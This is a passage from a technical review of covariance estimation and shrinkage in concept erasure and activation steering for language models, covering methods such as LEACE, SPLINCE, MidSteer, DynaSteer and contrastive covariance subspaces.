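|---|---|---|---|
| Profession, with gender erased | 75,000 biographies | 768 | 0.01 |
| Toxicity, with language erased | 3,334 texts | 768 | 0.23 |
| Factual gender, with stereotype erased | 2,409 prompts | 4,096–5,120 | 1.7–2.1 |
| Resolving a pronoun, with stereotype erased | 792 sentences | 4,096–5,120 | 5.2–6.5 |

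In the first two tasks, a regularised classifier refitted after erasure was more accurate with SPLINCE than with LEACE or SAL, and the gap widened as the concept and the task became more correlated. In the biographies, when gender and the label "professor" matched in 90% of cases, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the task covariance and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLINCE kept all of it by design.

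The third task used prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", built from 219 professions and 11 templates. Each profession has a stereotype score and a factual score for its link with the male gender. For example, "waiter" has a high factual score and "waitress" a low one. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of three Llama models and tested them on 101 other professions. They estimated how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", where a multiplier of 1 means the score has no effect.

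| Edit | Llama 2 7B: stereotype | Llama 2 7B: factual | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Llama 3 8B: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 15.7 | 4.0 | 19.0 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.9 | 0.87 | 3.5 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.1 | 0.88 | 7.7 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.3 | 0.82 | 13.4 |

All three edits removed the stereotype's influence on new professions and slightly reversed it. LEACE kept more of the factual effect than SAL, even though the sample had fewer examples than dimensions. This supports the idea that the pseudoinverse can help when variances are unequal. The scores vary only between professions, so the sample is closer to 219 independent examples than to 2,409.

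In Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE raised the factual effect by half instead of just preserving it, and when Holstege and colleagues edited the last nine layers, the effect rose from 15.7 to 78. Keeping the covariance between activations and a label therefore does not guarantee that the model will use the label as before.

In the fourth task, the model had to name which of two people a pronoun refers to, and SPLINCE had to preserve the covariance with 40 professions. When applied to the last layer, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other edits in two of three models, but in Llama 2 7B its accuracy fell as Holstege and colleagues edited more layers. They suspect that the large number of task directions caused the drop. Sampling error is also a plausible cause, since 792 sentences provide only about 20 examples for estimating each profession's mean. Refitting SPLINCE on more sentences with the same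 40 professions would distinguish between the two explanations.

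## What does shrinkage repair, and what does it leave?

Collecting more examples can reduce collateral distortion, and so can shrinking the sample covariance toward a simpler matrix before inverting it. The simpler matrix is usually a multiple of the identity, which treats all directions as equally variable. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, but the simpler matrix has almost no sampling error, so mixing it with the sample covariance can be more accurate than using the sample covariance alone.

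### The Ledoit–Wolf mixture

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, derive the best mixture of this kind. They look for the weight $\gamma$ and the scale $\nu$ that minimise the expected squared error of

$$\gamma\,\nu I+(1-\gamma)\,\hat\Sigma .$$

The sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$ is right on average, so the error splits into two parts without a cross term:

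$$\frac{\gamma^2}{d}\,\|\Sigma-\nu I\|_F^2+\frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{d}\,E\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|_F^2 .$$

The first part is the bias from using the identity, and the second is sampling error. The scale $\nu$ appears only in the first part, which is smallest when $\nu$ equals the average true eigenvalue $m$. Let $A$ be the value of $\|\Sigma-mI\|_F^2/d$, which is the variance of the true eigenvalues, and let $B$ be the sampling error $E\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|_F^2/d$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\gamma$ to zero gives $\gamma A=(1-\gamma)B$, and therefore

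$$\gamma=\frac{B}{A+B}.$$

The remaining error is $AB/(A+B)$, which is smaller than $B$ by the fraction $\gamma$. If the best weight on the identity is 1%, shrinkage removes only 1% of the squared error. The derivation assumes independent examples with a known mean and finite fourth moments, but it doesn't require Gaussian data.

$A$ and $B$ depend on the true covariance, so Ledoit and Wolf estimate them from the sample:

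1. Estimate $m$ by the average sample eigenvalue, $\hat m=\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma/d$.
2. Estimate $A+B$ by the variance of the sample eigenvalues around $\hat m$. Sampling error increases this variance by $B$ on average.
3. Estimate $B$ from how much the matrices $x_ix_i^\top$ of single examples scatter around their average:

$$\hat B=\frac{1}{n^2d}\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_ix_i^\top-\hat\Sigma\|_F^2 .$$

They cap $\hat B$ at the value from step 2, so the weight never exceeds 1. They prove that when $d$ and $n$ grow together, the estimated weight does as well as the best one. The proof needs stronger conditions than the derivation, including bounded eighth moments.

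Suppose $d=4{,}096$ and $n=8{,}192$, and half the true eigenvalues are 0.5 and half are 1.5. Then $m=1$ and $A=0.25$. For Gaussian data, $B$ is close to $(d/n)\,m^2=0.5$, so $\gamma=0.5/0.75=2/3$. The mixture has an error of 0.17, compared with 0.5 for the sample covariance and 0.25 for the identity alone. The sample eigenvalues have a variance of about 0.75, of which 0.5 is attributed to sampling in step 3.

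Shrinkage changes each sample eigenvalue $\hat\ell$ to $2/3+\hat\ell/3$. The Marchenko–Pastur range puts the sample eigenvalues between 0.04 and 4.4, so the new ones lie between 0.68 and 2.1. The inverse now multiplies any direction by at most 1.5, compared with up to 23 before shrinkage.

Shrinkage leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. By design, the new eigenvalues have a variance of 0.08, less than the true 0.25, because each sample eigenvector mixes directions of high and low variance, so the true variance along it is closer to the average. Ledoit and Wolf write that statisticians should avoid extreme eigenvalues because "they know that they have the wrong eigenvectors".

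### Shrinkage in EleutherAI's library

EleutherAI's concept-erasure library, the reference code for LEACE, adopted shrinkage in June 2023. Nora Belrose announced the change on GitHub, where norabelrose (2023), in *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation*, described it as a way to make covariance estimates robust to small samples. The first version used the Rao–Blackwell form of the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which assumes Gaussian data:

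$$\gamma=\frac{\frac{n-2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma^2)+(\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma)^2}{(n+2)\left[\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma^2)-(\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma)^2/d\right]}.$$

A commenter corrected a sign in the denominator, but the posted code has another error. It squares the matrix entry by entry before taking the trace, which leaves out the off-diagonal entries and makes the denominator too small and the weight too large. In the example above, the weight would reach its cap of 1 instead of 2/3, which would turn LEACE into mean projection.

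Later in the same thread, Belrose switched the library to a formula from Bodnar, Gupta and Parolya (2013), in *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator*. With the identity as the target, the weight is

$$\gamma=\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma)^2/n}{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma^2)-(\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma)^2/d}.$$

The new formula replaces Ledoit and Wolf's $\hat B$ with $(\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma)^2/(nd)$, which is faster to compute. It is "distribution-free" in that the data need not be Gaussian, but it assumes that activations have the form $\Sigma^{1/2}z$, where the coordinates of $z$ are independent and have finite moments of order slightly above four. In simulations with Gaussian data, Bodnar and colleagues found no significant difference between their estimator and Ledoit and Wolf's.

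The PyPI description of release 0.2.4, *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, explains how the library accumulates covariances in batches but does not mention shrinkage. Anyone publishing results from the library should therefore state whether shrinkage was on, especially if $n$ is not much larger than $d$.

### The best weight for the matrix and for the edit

Since a constant factor in the covariance cancels from LEACE's $q$, using the mixture is the same as adding a constant

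$$\lambda=\frac{\gamma\,m}{1-\gamma}$$

to the diagonal of the sample covariance, which statisticians call a ridge. The Ledoit–Wolf formula is one rule for choosing $\lambda$, and it minimises the error of the covariance matrix. The inverse is a different target, with its own estimator in *Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator for Large Dimensional Precision Matrix* (2013). LEACE needs something more specific still, a low within-class variance of the score $q^\top x$ on new data.

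Random matrix theory gives that variance approximately for any $\lambda$, if the data are Gaussian and the mean difference is known. Let $\ell_i$ be the eigenvalues of the true within-class covariance. Fitting with the ridge $\lambda$ is like using the true covariance with a larger ridge $\lambda_*$, which solves

$$\lambda=\lambda_*\left(1-\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\ell_i}{\ell_i+\lambda_*}\right),$$

and then multiplying the collateral distortion by

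$$\left(1-\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\ell_i^2}{(\ell_i+\lambda_*)^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

With no ridge and $n>d$, the formula gives the earlier factor $n/(n-d)$. A larger ridge lowers the multiplier but moves $q$ further from its ideal direction.

When the mean difference is spread evenly over the eigenvectors in the example with eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.5, the Ledoit–Wolf weight reduces collateral distortion from 2.0 to 1.22 times the minimum. This is nearly optimal, since the best possible weight gives 1.21.

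Shrinkage does much worse for the eigenvalues $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots,\tfrac1{4096}$. Their variance $A$ is 84 times $m^2$, mostly because of the few largest, so the formula puts almost no weight on the identity. The table shows collateral distortion relative to LEACE with the exact covariance. Mean projection's is 4.4 at every sample size.

| Examples | No shrinkage | Ledoit–Wolf | Ledoit–Wolf weight | Best weight | Best weight for the edit |
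|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 (pseudoinverse) | 2.0 | 4.7% | 1.8 | 57% |
| 4,096 ($d$) | no finite average | 2.9 | 1.2% | 1.4 | 32% |
| 8,192 ($2d$) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.6% | 1.3 | 23% |
| 40,960 ($10d$) | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.1% | 1.08 | 7% |

At $n=d$, the Ledoit–Wolf weight of 1.2% prevents the extreme distortion of the unregularised edit, although it reduces the matrix's squared error by only 1.2%. The corresponding $\lambda$ is $2.6\times10^{-5}$, about a ninth of the smallest true eigenvalue. This weight is still far too low for the edit. Distortion remains higher with 4,096 examples than with 1,000, so Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage lowers the peak at $n=d$ but doesn't remove it.

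The best weight for the edit also depends on where the mean difference lies. If it lies along a single eigenvector, mean projection is already optimal and the best weight is 100%. The Ledoit–Wolf rule can't adapt to this because it doesn't use the mean difference. One could instead choose the weight that minimizes the within-class variance of $q^\top x$ on held-out data, with $q$ scaled so that $q^\top\hat\delta=1$. These figures come from theory and have not been tested on real activations.

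### A few very large variances

An attention sink makes the problem worse. In the earlier illustration, one random token in 512 has an extra component along a single direction, with a squared length 1,000 times the total variance of the other tokens. If the other variances are all equal and the sample has 8,192 tokens, the Ledoit–Wolf weight without the sink would be close to 100%, as it should be.

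With the sink, the weight falls to about 6%, which raises each ordinary variance by 18%. The formula in EleutherAI's library gives only about 0.03%, which raises it by less than 0.1%. Ledoit and Wolf's $\hat B$ includes the scatter caused by a few enormous tokens, while the trace in the library's formula barely reflects it. The theorem behind the library's formula also requires the largest eigenvalue to grow no faster than $\sqrt d$, which is 64 at this width, but the variance along the sink direction is about 8,000 times the ordinary variance.

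A better target than the identity would help. Bodnar and colleagues simulated data whose eigenvalues were 0.1, 5 and 10 in equal shares, and used a diagonal target with three levels in the same places. They reported an improvement over the identity target of about 40% for $d/n=1/3$ and, with different levels, about 20% for $d/n=2$. Their target required knowing in advance which coordinates had high variance.

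A comment in Belrose's code suggests trying the diagonal of the sample covariance as the shrinkage target. That should suit activations where a few coordinates have a very large scale, because each coordinate would keep its own variance. It would not help much if the large direction were spread over many coordinates. Leaving sink tokens out of both the fit and the edit, as suggested earlier, removes the cause of the problem.

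### Errors that remain after shrinkage

Shrinkage does not reduce the residual concept signal, because an eraser for a two-valued concept deletes the estimated direction $\hat\delta$ whatever covariance it uses. At $d=4{,}096$, $n=d$ and a separation of $D=4$, the best linear classifier still reaches 81% accuracy on new data after erasure. Shrinking the mean difference by a constant factor doesn't help either, because its direction stays the same.

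The same holds for concepts with more values. As long as the covariance has an inverse, LEACE deletes exactly the directions of the estimated cross-covariance. Shrinking the covariance therefore cannot prevent LEACE from deleting the spurious directions that sampling noise adds.

Correlated tokens make the estimated weight too small, because both formulas treat every token as an independent example. With 2,048 tokens per text and a within-text correlation of 0.1, the true sampling error of the covariance is about 21 times what it would be if the tokens were independent. The function in Belrose's post takes $n$ as an argument, so a user could pass the effective sample size for variances instead of the number of tokens.

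### Other estimators

Oracle-approximating shrinkage has the same identity target as Ledoit–Wolf but uses a different formula for the weight. The scikit-learn guide *Covariance estimation* notes that this method assumes Gaussian data. It and the Rao–Blackwell version come from the same 2010 paper by Chen, Wiesel, Eldar and Hero, and both are refinements for small samples. With thousands of examples and dimensions, they give nearly the same weight as the formulas above unless the tails are heavy, so they have the same weakness when a few variances are very large.

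Nonlinear shrinkage also keeps the sample eigenvectors but corrects each eigenvalue separately, so a few large eigenvalues don't limit how much it can raise thousands of small ones. *Symmetry-Aware Convex Shrinkage for High-Dimensional Covariance Estimation* (Thornton, 2026) describes a version from 2020 that computes the corrections from the estimated density of the sample eigenvalues. In principle this suits activations better than a single shrinkage weight, though the density is hard to estimate where there are only a few isolated eigenvalues.

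Thornton's own method replaces the identity with a target that has a symmetry suited to the data, such as the grid structure of an image. Combining this target with nonlinear shrinkage helped slightly on stock returns but substantially hurt results on small samples of image patches. Thornton recommends ordinary Ledoit–Wolf as the baseline when examples are not scarce. None of the six datasets contained language-model activations, whose coordinates have no obvious symmetry.

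A diagonal estimate keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets all covariances to zero. It requires estimating only $d$ numbers, each with a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ for Gaussian data, so it works even with far fewer examples than dimensions. However, it misses high-variance directions that combine several coordinates, and its result depends on the coordinate system in which the model stores its activations.

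Truncation keeps the top $K$ eigenvectors and ignores the rest, so small eigenvalues never enter the inverse. But it can also make erasure fail. If the whitening in LEACE's three steps uses only $K$ components, the edit removes only the part of $\hat\delta$ that lies in their span, and the class means still differ along the rest, even on the fitting data. The form $x-\hat\delta q^\top(x-\hat\mu)$ avoids this because it subtracts along the whole of $\hat\delta$, and the truncated covariance affects only $q$.

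Boudjemaa and colleagues go further and correct the top components. They assume that the noise has the same variance in every other direction, which lets them invert the spiked-model formula to estimate the true variance from the sample eigenvalue. In the earlier example with $d=4{,}096$ and $n=1{,}000$, a direction with a true variance of 4 has a sample eigenvalue of 9.5, and the correction recovers the 4. They then rescale each component to compensate for the angle between the estimated and the true eigenvector. In their simulations, this improved the estimates of cluster means. But the estimated eigenvector is still 61 degrees from the true one, and real activations do not have equal noise in all other directions, as the correction assumes they do.

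### HERALD's comparison on real activations

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, compared several of these estimators on real activations. Their system, HERALD, detects harmful prompts. At each layer it computes the covariance-adjusted direction between harmful and safe prompts and projects the activation of the last token onto it. A small neural network then classifies the prompt from seven features of how the projection changes across layers. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

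| Direction | Full training set | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance, plain inverse | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Diagonal covariance | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Fixed ridge, $\lambda=0.01$ | 86.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 79.6 |
| Mean difference, no covariance | 85.8 | not reported |
| Random direction | 77.2 | not reported |

Some regularisation is necessary, but the choice of method matters much less. On the full training set, Ledoit–Wolf beats the plain mean difference by 0.5 points and the ridge by only 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 that Mohammad and Bayazıt treat as significant.

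Sadeghi and Becker write that Ledoit–Wolf has a particular advantage when data are scarce, but in their own results with 100 examples, the fixed ridge scores 2.1 points higher. This may be because the ridge shrank the covariance more. Their Llama activations have an average variance of about 0.01, so a ridge of 0.01 is equivalent to a weight of 50% on the identity. The same ridge would do almost nothing in Gemma-3-12B, where the variances are in the thousands, so this result doesn't justify using 0.01 elsewhere.

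The plain inverse does worse than a random direction, which sampling error in the direction alone would not explain. A likely reason is that HERALD trains its classifier on the same prompts it used to fit the directions. With fewer examples than dimensions, a fitted direction can separate those prompts almost perfectly, so the classifier learns to rely on a separation that is absent in new prompts. Random directions avoid this problem because they are not fitted to the prompts.

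Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the failure to having far more dimensions than examples. That fits the result for 100 examples, but not the result for the full training set, which they list as having more than 10,000 examples. With that many independent examples in 4,096 dimensions, and with exact arithmetic, the direction from the plain inverse should have a cosine of at least 0.77 with the true direction after whitening. Rounding errors or nearly duplicate prompts could have made the covariance matrix almost singular, as happened with Llama-2-7B in Gupta and colleagues' editing experiments. Reporting the smallest eigenvalues at each layer would help find the cause.

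## Does adjusting for covariance improve steering when examples are few?

HERALD only reads activations, while steering has to push them.

The argument for adjustment is that the mean difference $\delta$ includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. The covariance-adjusted direction $\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each class, for example because of topic or text length. This also reduces noise when examples are few, because the sampling error of the estimated mean difference has variance $4\ell/n$ along a direction with variance $\ell$, and the adjustment gives the noisiest directions the least weight.

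The argument against adjusting for covariance is that the classes differ along $\delta$, not along $\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$. In the earlier example with $\delta=(1,1)$ and variances of 1 and 100, the adjusted direction is $(1,\,0.01)$. Pushing along it hardly changes the second coordinate, although the classes differ equally in both. Steering this way would therefore have little effect on later layers that rely on the second coordinate. Estimating the inverse covariance also adds its own sampling error.

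### Sadeghi and Becker's comparison

Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\hat\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat\delta .$$

They measured the ridge $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. At $\lambda=\tau$ the sample covariance and the identity get equal weight. They tried 13 ridges from $0.001\tau$ to $1{,}000\tau$, as well as the mean difference with no covariance adjustment.

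The concepts were sentiment, from Yelp reviews, and truthfulness, from true and false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each direction was tested as a probe by its AUROC on held-out texts, and for steering by adding it to the activations. The steering measure for truthfulness was how much the true answer gained in log-likelihood over the best false one. For sentiment, it was the log-odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

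A stronger edit usually has a larger steering effect, so they compared directions at the strength where each one's side effect reached the same small, fixed limit. They measured the side effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the edit on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences.

The table lists the ridges within one standard error of the best. The last two columns show the steering effect at $\lambda=\tau$ divided by the mean difference's effect.

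| Concept and model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Effect at $\tau$ | Effect at $\tau$, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | $\tau$–$3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | $\tau$ | $100\tau$–$316\tau$ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | $0.3\tau$–$\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
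| Sentiment, Gemma | $\tau$ | $10\tau$–$32\tau$ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The directions that steered best were much closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. A sweep over ten layers per model gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

For truthfulness, no ridge steered clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, an intermediate ridge chosen on one set of reviews steered 27% to 56% better on another set. But the directions came from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts had only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

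The matched result for truthfulness in Gemma is an exception, with a ratio of 1.30. The ratio is this high mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19, which made it a weak baseline.

Most of the pattern is explained by a simple model in which only the part of a push along $\delta$ changes behaviour, so a direction's effect is its cosine with $\delta$ times the strength that the side-effect budget allows. At $\lambda=\tau$ the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed only 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength. The model predicted where steering peaked in all six cases but underestimated the effects in Gemma.

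Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models toward saying "I don't know" on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and compared each direction with a random one at the same level of side effects. The table shows the increase in abstentions, in percentage points, on questions where the model's wrong answers varied from sample to sample.

| Direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 44 | 30 | 18 |
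| Best probe | 32 | 28 | 18 |
| Random | 7 | 9 | 1 |

For this concept, the best probe steered as well or nearly as well as the mean difference in two of the three models. The random direction also helps in judging estimation error, because a direction that is mostly noise would act much like a random one and still change some answers. On errors where at least one sampled answer had been right, the mean difference produced correct answers in 11%, 3% and 3% of cases, and the random direction in 6%, 6% and 9%. Without the random control, readers could easily have credited these corrections to the concept.

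### Noise or geometry?

Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from 1,000 reviews and from 2,944 answers to 408 questions, so $d/n$ in Llama was 4.1 and 1.4. With so few examples, as $\lambda$ approaches zero, $w_\lambda$ approaches the part of $\hat\delta$ perpendicular to every within-class deviation in the sample, rather than Fisher's discriminant. Raising the ridge reduces the noise in the inverse covariance and also turns the direction toward $\hat\delta$, so the best ridge depends on both effects.

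For probing, the peak near $\tau$ is probably due to the small sample. With an exact covariance, the best linear probe for Gaussian classes needs no ridge. In the earlier calculation for eigenvalues $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$, the best weight on the identity fell from 57% with 1,000 examples (a ridge of $1.3\tau$) to 7% with 40,960 examples (a ridge of $0.08\tau$). More data should therefore move the probing peak to a smaller ridge, further from the mean difference.

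Noise can also affect where steering peaks, through $\hat\delta$ itself. Suppose each coordinate of the true $\delta$ has an independent Gaussian prior with variance $\|\delta\|^2/d$. If the covariance is known, the best estimate of $\delta$ multiplies the component of $\hat\delta$ along a direction with variance $\ell$ by

$$\frac{\|\delta\|^2/d}{\|\delta\|^2/d+4\ell/n}=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\ell},\qquad \lambda=\frac{n}{4R}\,\tau ,$$

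where $R$ is again the total variance divided by $\|\delta\|^2$. This is the ridge formula. With $n=1{,}000$ and $R=10$ the best ridge is $25\tau$, which lies in the range where steering peaked. But the possible gain is small. The plain mean difference already has a cosine of 0.98 with the truth, so removing its noise can improve the cosine by at most 2%. This cannot explain gains of 27% to 56%.

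The weak steering at $\lambda=\tau$ is harder to interpret. The table shows the cosine between $w_\tau$ and $\delta$ for two possible positions of the mean difference, with the same eigenvalues and $d=4{,}096$. It uses the random-matrix approximation from the discussion of shrinkage and assumes that $\delta$ is known.

| Examples for the covariance | $\delta$ along the 18th eigenvector | 85% of $\|\delta\|^2$ in the top ten eigenvectors, 15% spread over all |
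|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 40,960 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Exact covariance | 1.00 | 0.41 |

With 1,000 examples, the two cases give similar cosines, both within the measured range of 0.25 to 0.46, even though the low cosine comes entirely from noise in one case and almost entirely from geometry in the other. Noise cannot fully explain the low cosines in the real models. If $\delta$ lay along a single eigenvector, as in the noise-only case, the mean difference would have been the best probe, but the adjusted directions separated held-out texts much better.

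Varying $n$ at a fixed ridge would show whether noise or geometry causes the weak steering at $\tau$. One could fit the directions on subsets of 500 to 40,000 examples, keep $\lambda$ at fixed multiples of a $\tau$ computed from all the data, and test every direction on the same prompts at the same level of side effects. Half of the runs would take $\hat\delta$ from the full dataset and half from the subset, to separate errors in the covariance from errors in the mean difference. If noise is the cause, the steering effect at $\tau$ relative to that of the mean difference should rise with $n$. If geometry is the cause, this relative effect should stay flat while the probing peak moves to smaller ridges.

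Sadeghi and Becker did not vary $n$. The full Yelp dataset is large enough to do so, with more than half a million reviews, but TruthfulQA has only 5,882 labelled answers. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) also found that covariance-adjusted directions mostly steered worse than mean differences. They attribute this to too few samples, though geometry could produce the same result.

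### Using the covariance to decide how far to push

MidSteer, the method that Gaintseva and colleagues propose, avoids pushing along the adjusted direction. It replaces a source concept with a target concept by giving the edited activations the cross-covariance with the source label that the originals had with the target label. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the cross-covariances with the source and target labels. Among all affine maps that meet this condition, the one that changes activations least is

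$$x'=x+(c_2-c_1)\,q^\top(x-\mu),\qquad q=\frac{\Sigma^+c_1}{c_1^\top\Sigma^+c_1}.$$

Setting $c_2=0$ gives LEACE. As with LEACE, an error in the covariance adds distortion but leaves the direction of the push intact.

Gaintseva and colleagues estimate the cross-covariances from 1,000 prompts and the covariance from 50,000 broad prompts unrelated to the concepts, without shrinkage. The 50,000 prompts provide about 12 examples per dimension at Llama-2-7B's width of 4,096. If the examples were independent and Gaussian, error in the covariance estimate would increase collateral distortion by about 9%.

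This division is useful when labelled examples are few, because one can compute the covariance once per model from unlabelled text and reuse it for every concept. However, the broad prompts must vary in roughly the same directions as the inputs to which the edit will be applied, or $q$ will suit the wrong data.

They tested MidSteer by turning toxicity into helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. They compared it with LEACE-Switch, which reverses the sign of a concept's cross-covariance, and with plain steering, which makes the same reversal without whitening. At the highest strength the results were:

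| Edit | Toxicity on harmful prompts | Helpfulness | Score on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Plain steering | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

Comparing plain steering with LEACE-Switch best indicates what the covariance contributes. LEACE-Switch did far less damage to unrelated concepts, but part of that difference may arise because plain steering also doesn't subtract the mean. MidSteer uses the same covariance as LEACE-Switch, so its further drop in toxicity comes from its different target.

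Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, use Fisher's discriminant for both measurement and steering. Their system, DynaSteer, is designed to keep a model's mathematical reasoning from going wrong. At sentence boundaries where the model was uncertain, they sampled ten continuations and kept only the cases where all ten reached the right answer or all ten failed. They grouped these examples by reasoning pattern and computed a Fisher direction for each group with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

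DynaSteer works on single attention heads, which have only 128 dimensions in the models tested. Ten examples per dimension is therefore 1,280 examples, compared with about 41,000 for a full activation of width 4,096. Splitting the data into groups partly offsets this advantage, because each group needs its own covariance. The paper's shrinkage formula adds the identity matrix without scaling it to the average variance. If the average variance $\tau$ were 0.01, a weight of only 5% would be equivalent to a ridge of about $5\tau$.

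Replacing the Fisher direction with the mean difference lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Benchmark | Fisher direction | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 74.8% | 72.6% |
| AMC23 (mathematics) | 47.5% | 42.5% |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 67.7% | 65.9% |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 54.5% | 52.9% |

The differences all favour the Fisher direction, but they are small and do not show that steering along it works better. The five-point difference on AMC23 is two problems out of 40, and the largest difference in number of problems is 18, on GSM8K.

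DynaSteer scores an activation along the chosen direction and pushes it only if the score is below the average for correct reasoning. With the mean difference, correct reasoning still received 39% of the push that incorrect reasoning received, and the Fisher direction reduced this share. The improvement could therefore come entirely from better scoring. Scoring with the Fisher direction and pushing along the mean difference would test this.

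### Contrastive covariance subspaces

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use covariances to filter the mean difference without inverting anything. Their method, CCS, needs examples of several concepts. It builds the steering vector for a target concept $t$ in four steps:

1. Subtract the average of all class means, $\mu_G$, from every activation.
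2. For each class $c$, compute the scatter $S_c=\Sigma_c+\delta_c\delta_c^\top$, where $\delta_c=\mu_c-\mu_G$.
3. Subtract $r$ times the average scatter of the other classes from $S_t$, and take the top $k$ eigenvectors of the result.
4. Project $\delta_t$ onto those eigenvectors and steer along the projection.

The filter keeps directions in which the target class has much more scatter than the other classes. Its only regularisation is the limit of $k$ directions.

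Xenos and colleagues tested whether CCS removes confounds by adding one to the training data. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five topics. They then fitted vectors on a balanced dataset and on one of equal size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. On the skewed data, the unfiltered vector $\delta_t$ scored 0.306, down 46% from 0.565 on the balanced data, and had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction. CCS scored 0.543, down 12%, and had a cosine of 0.07, although it had no topic labels. Deleting the known topic direction gave a score of 0.583.

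This is good evidence that the filter can remove a confound, but we can learn little from it about sampling error because both datasets were the same size. The filter also works only if the other classes vary along the confound. If every example of the target concept were formal and every other example informal, scatter along formality would be high for the target and low for the many other classes, so CCS would keep the formality direction.

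CCS also did well in ordinary tests. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B. AxBench scores range from 0 to 2, and all other scores range from 0 to 100. Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each coordinate separately.

| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Linear-AcT | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
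| CCS, $k=32$, $r=1$ | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| CCS, tuned per concept | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

With tuning, CCS beat every other steering method in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With the fixed setting in the table, it did so in 10 of the 12. Language models did most of the scoring, but 23 human raters ranked five methods on AxBench in the same order as the models did. Xenos and colleagues found that five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit. Scores peaked at 20 other concepts and were lower at 50.

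With two classes and $r=1$, the mean differences cancel in step 3 because $\delta_c=-\delta_t$. The subspace then depends only on the difference between the two class covariances. If the covariances are equal, sampling noise alone determines the subspace.

Even when the covariances do differ, chance differences between their estimates tend to be larger along high-variance directions, as in MANCE's covariance step. With 100 examples per class, the estimated variances along a fixed direction typically differ by chance by about 20% of the variance. Xenos and colleagues themselves warn that the scatter estimates become unreliable when data are very scarce.

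### Matching means and covariances

Adding $\delta$ moves the mean of one class onto the mean of the other but leaves its covariance unchanged. Gaintseva and colleagues describe an earlier method, Representation Surgery by Singh and colleagues (2024), as an affine map that matches the class means and, optionally, the covariances too. To match both with the smallest average squared change, one can use the optimal-transport map between two Gaussians:

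$$x'=\mu_1+A(x-\mu_0),\qquad A=\Sigma_0^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_0^{1/2}\Sigma_1\Sigma_0^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_0^{-1/2}.$$

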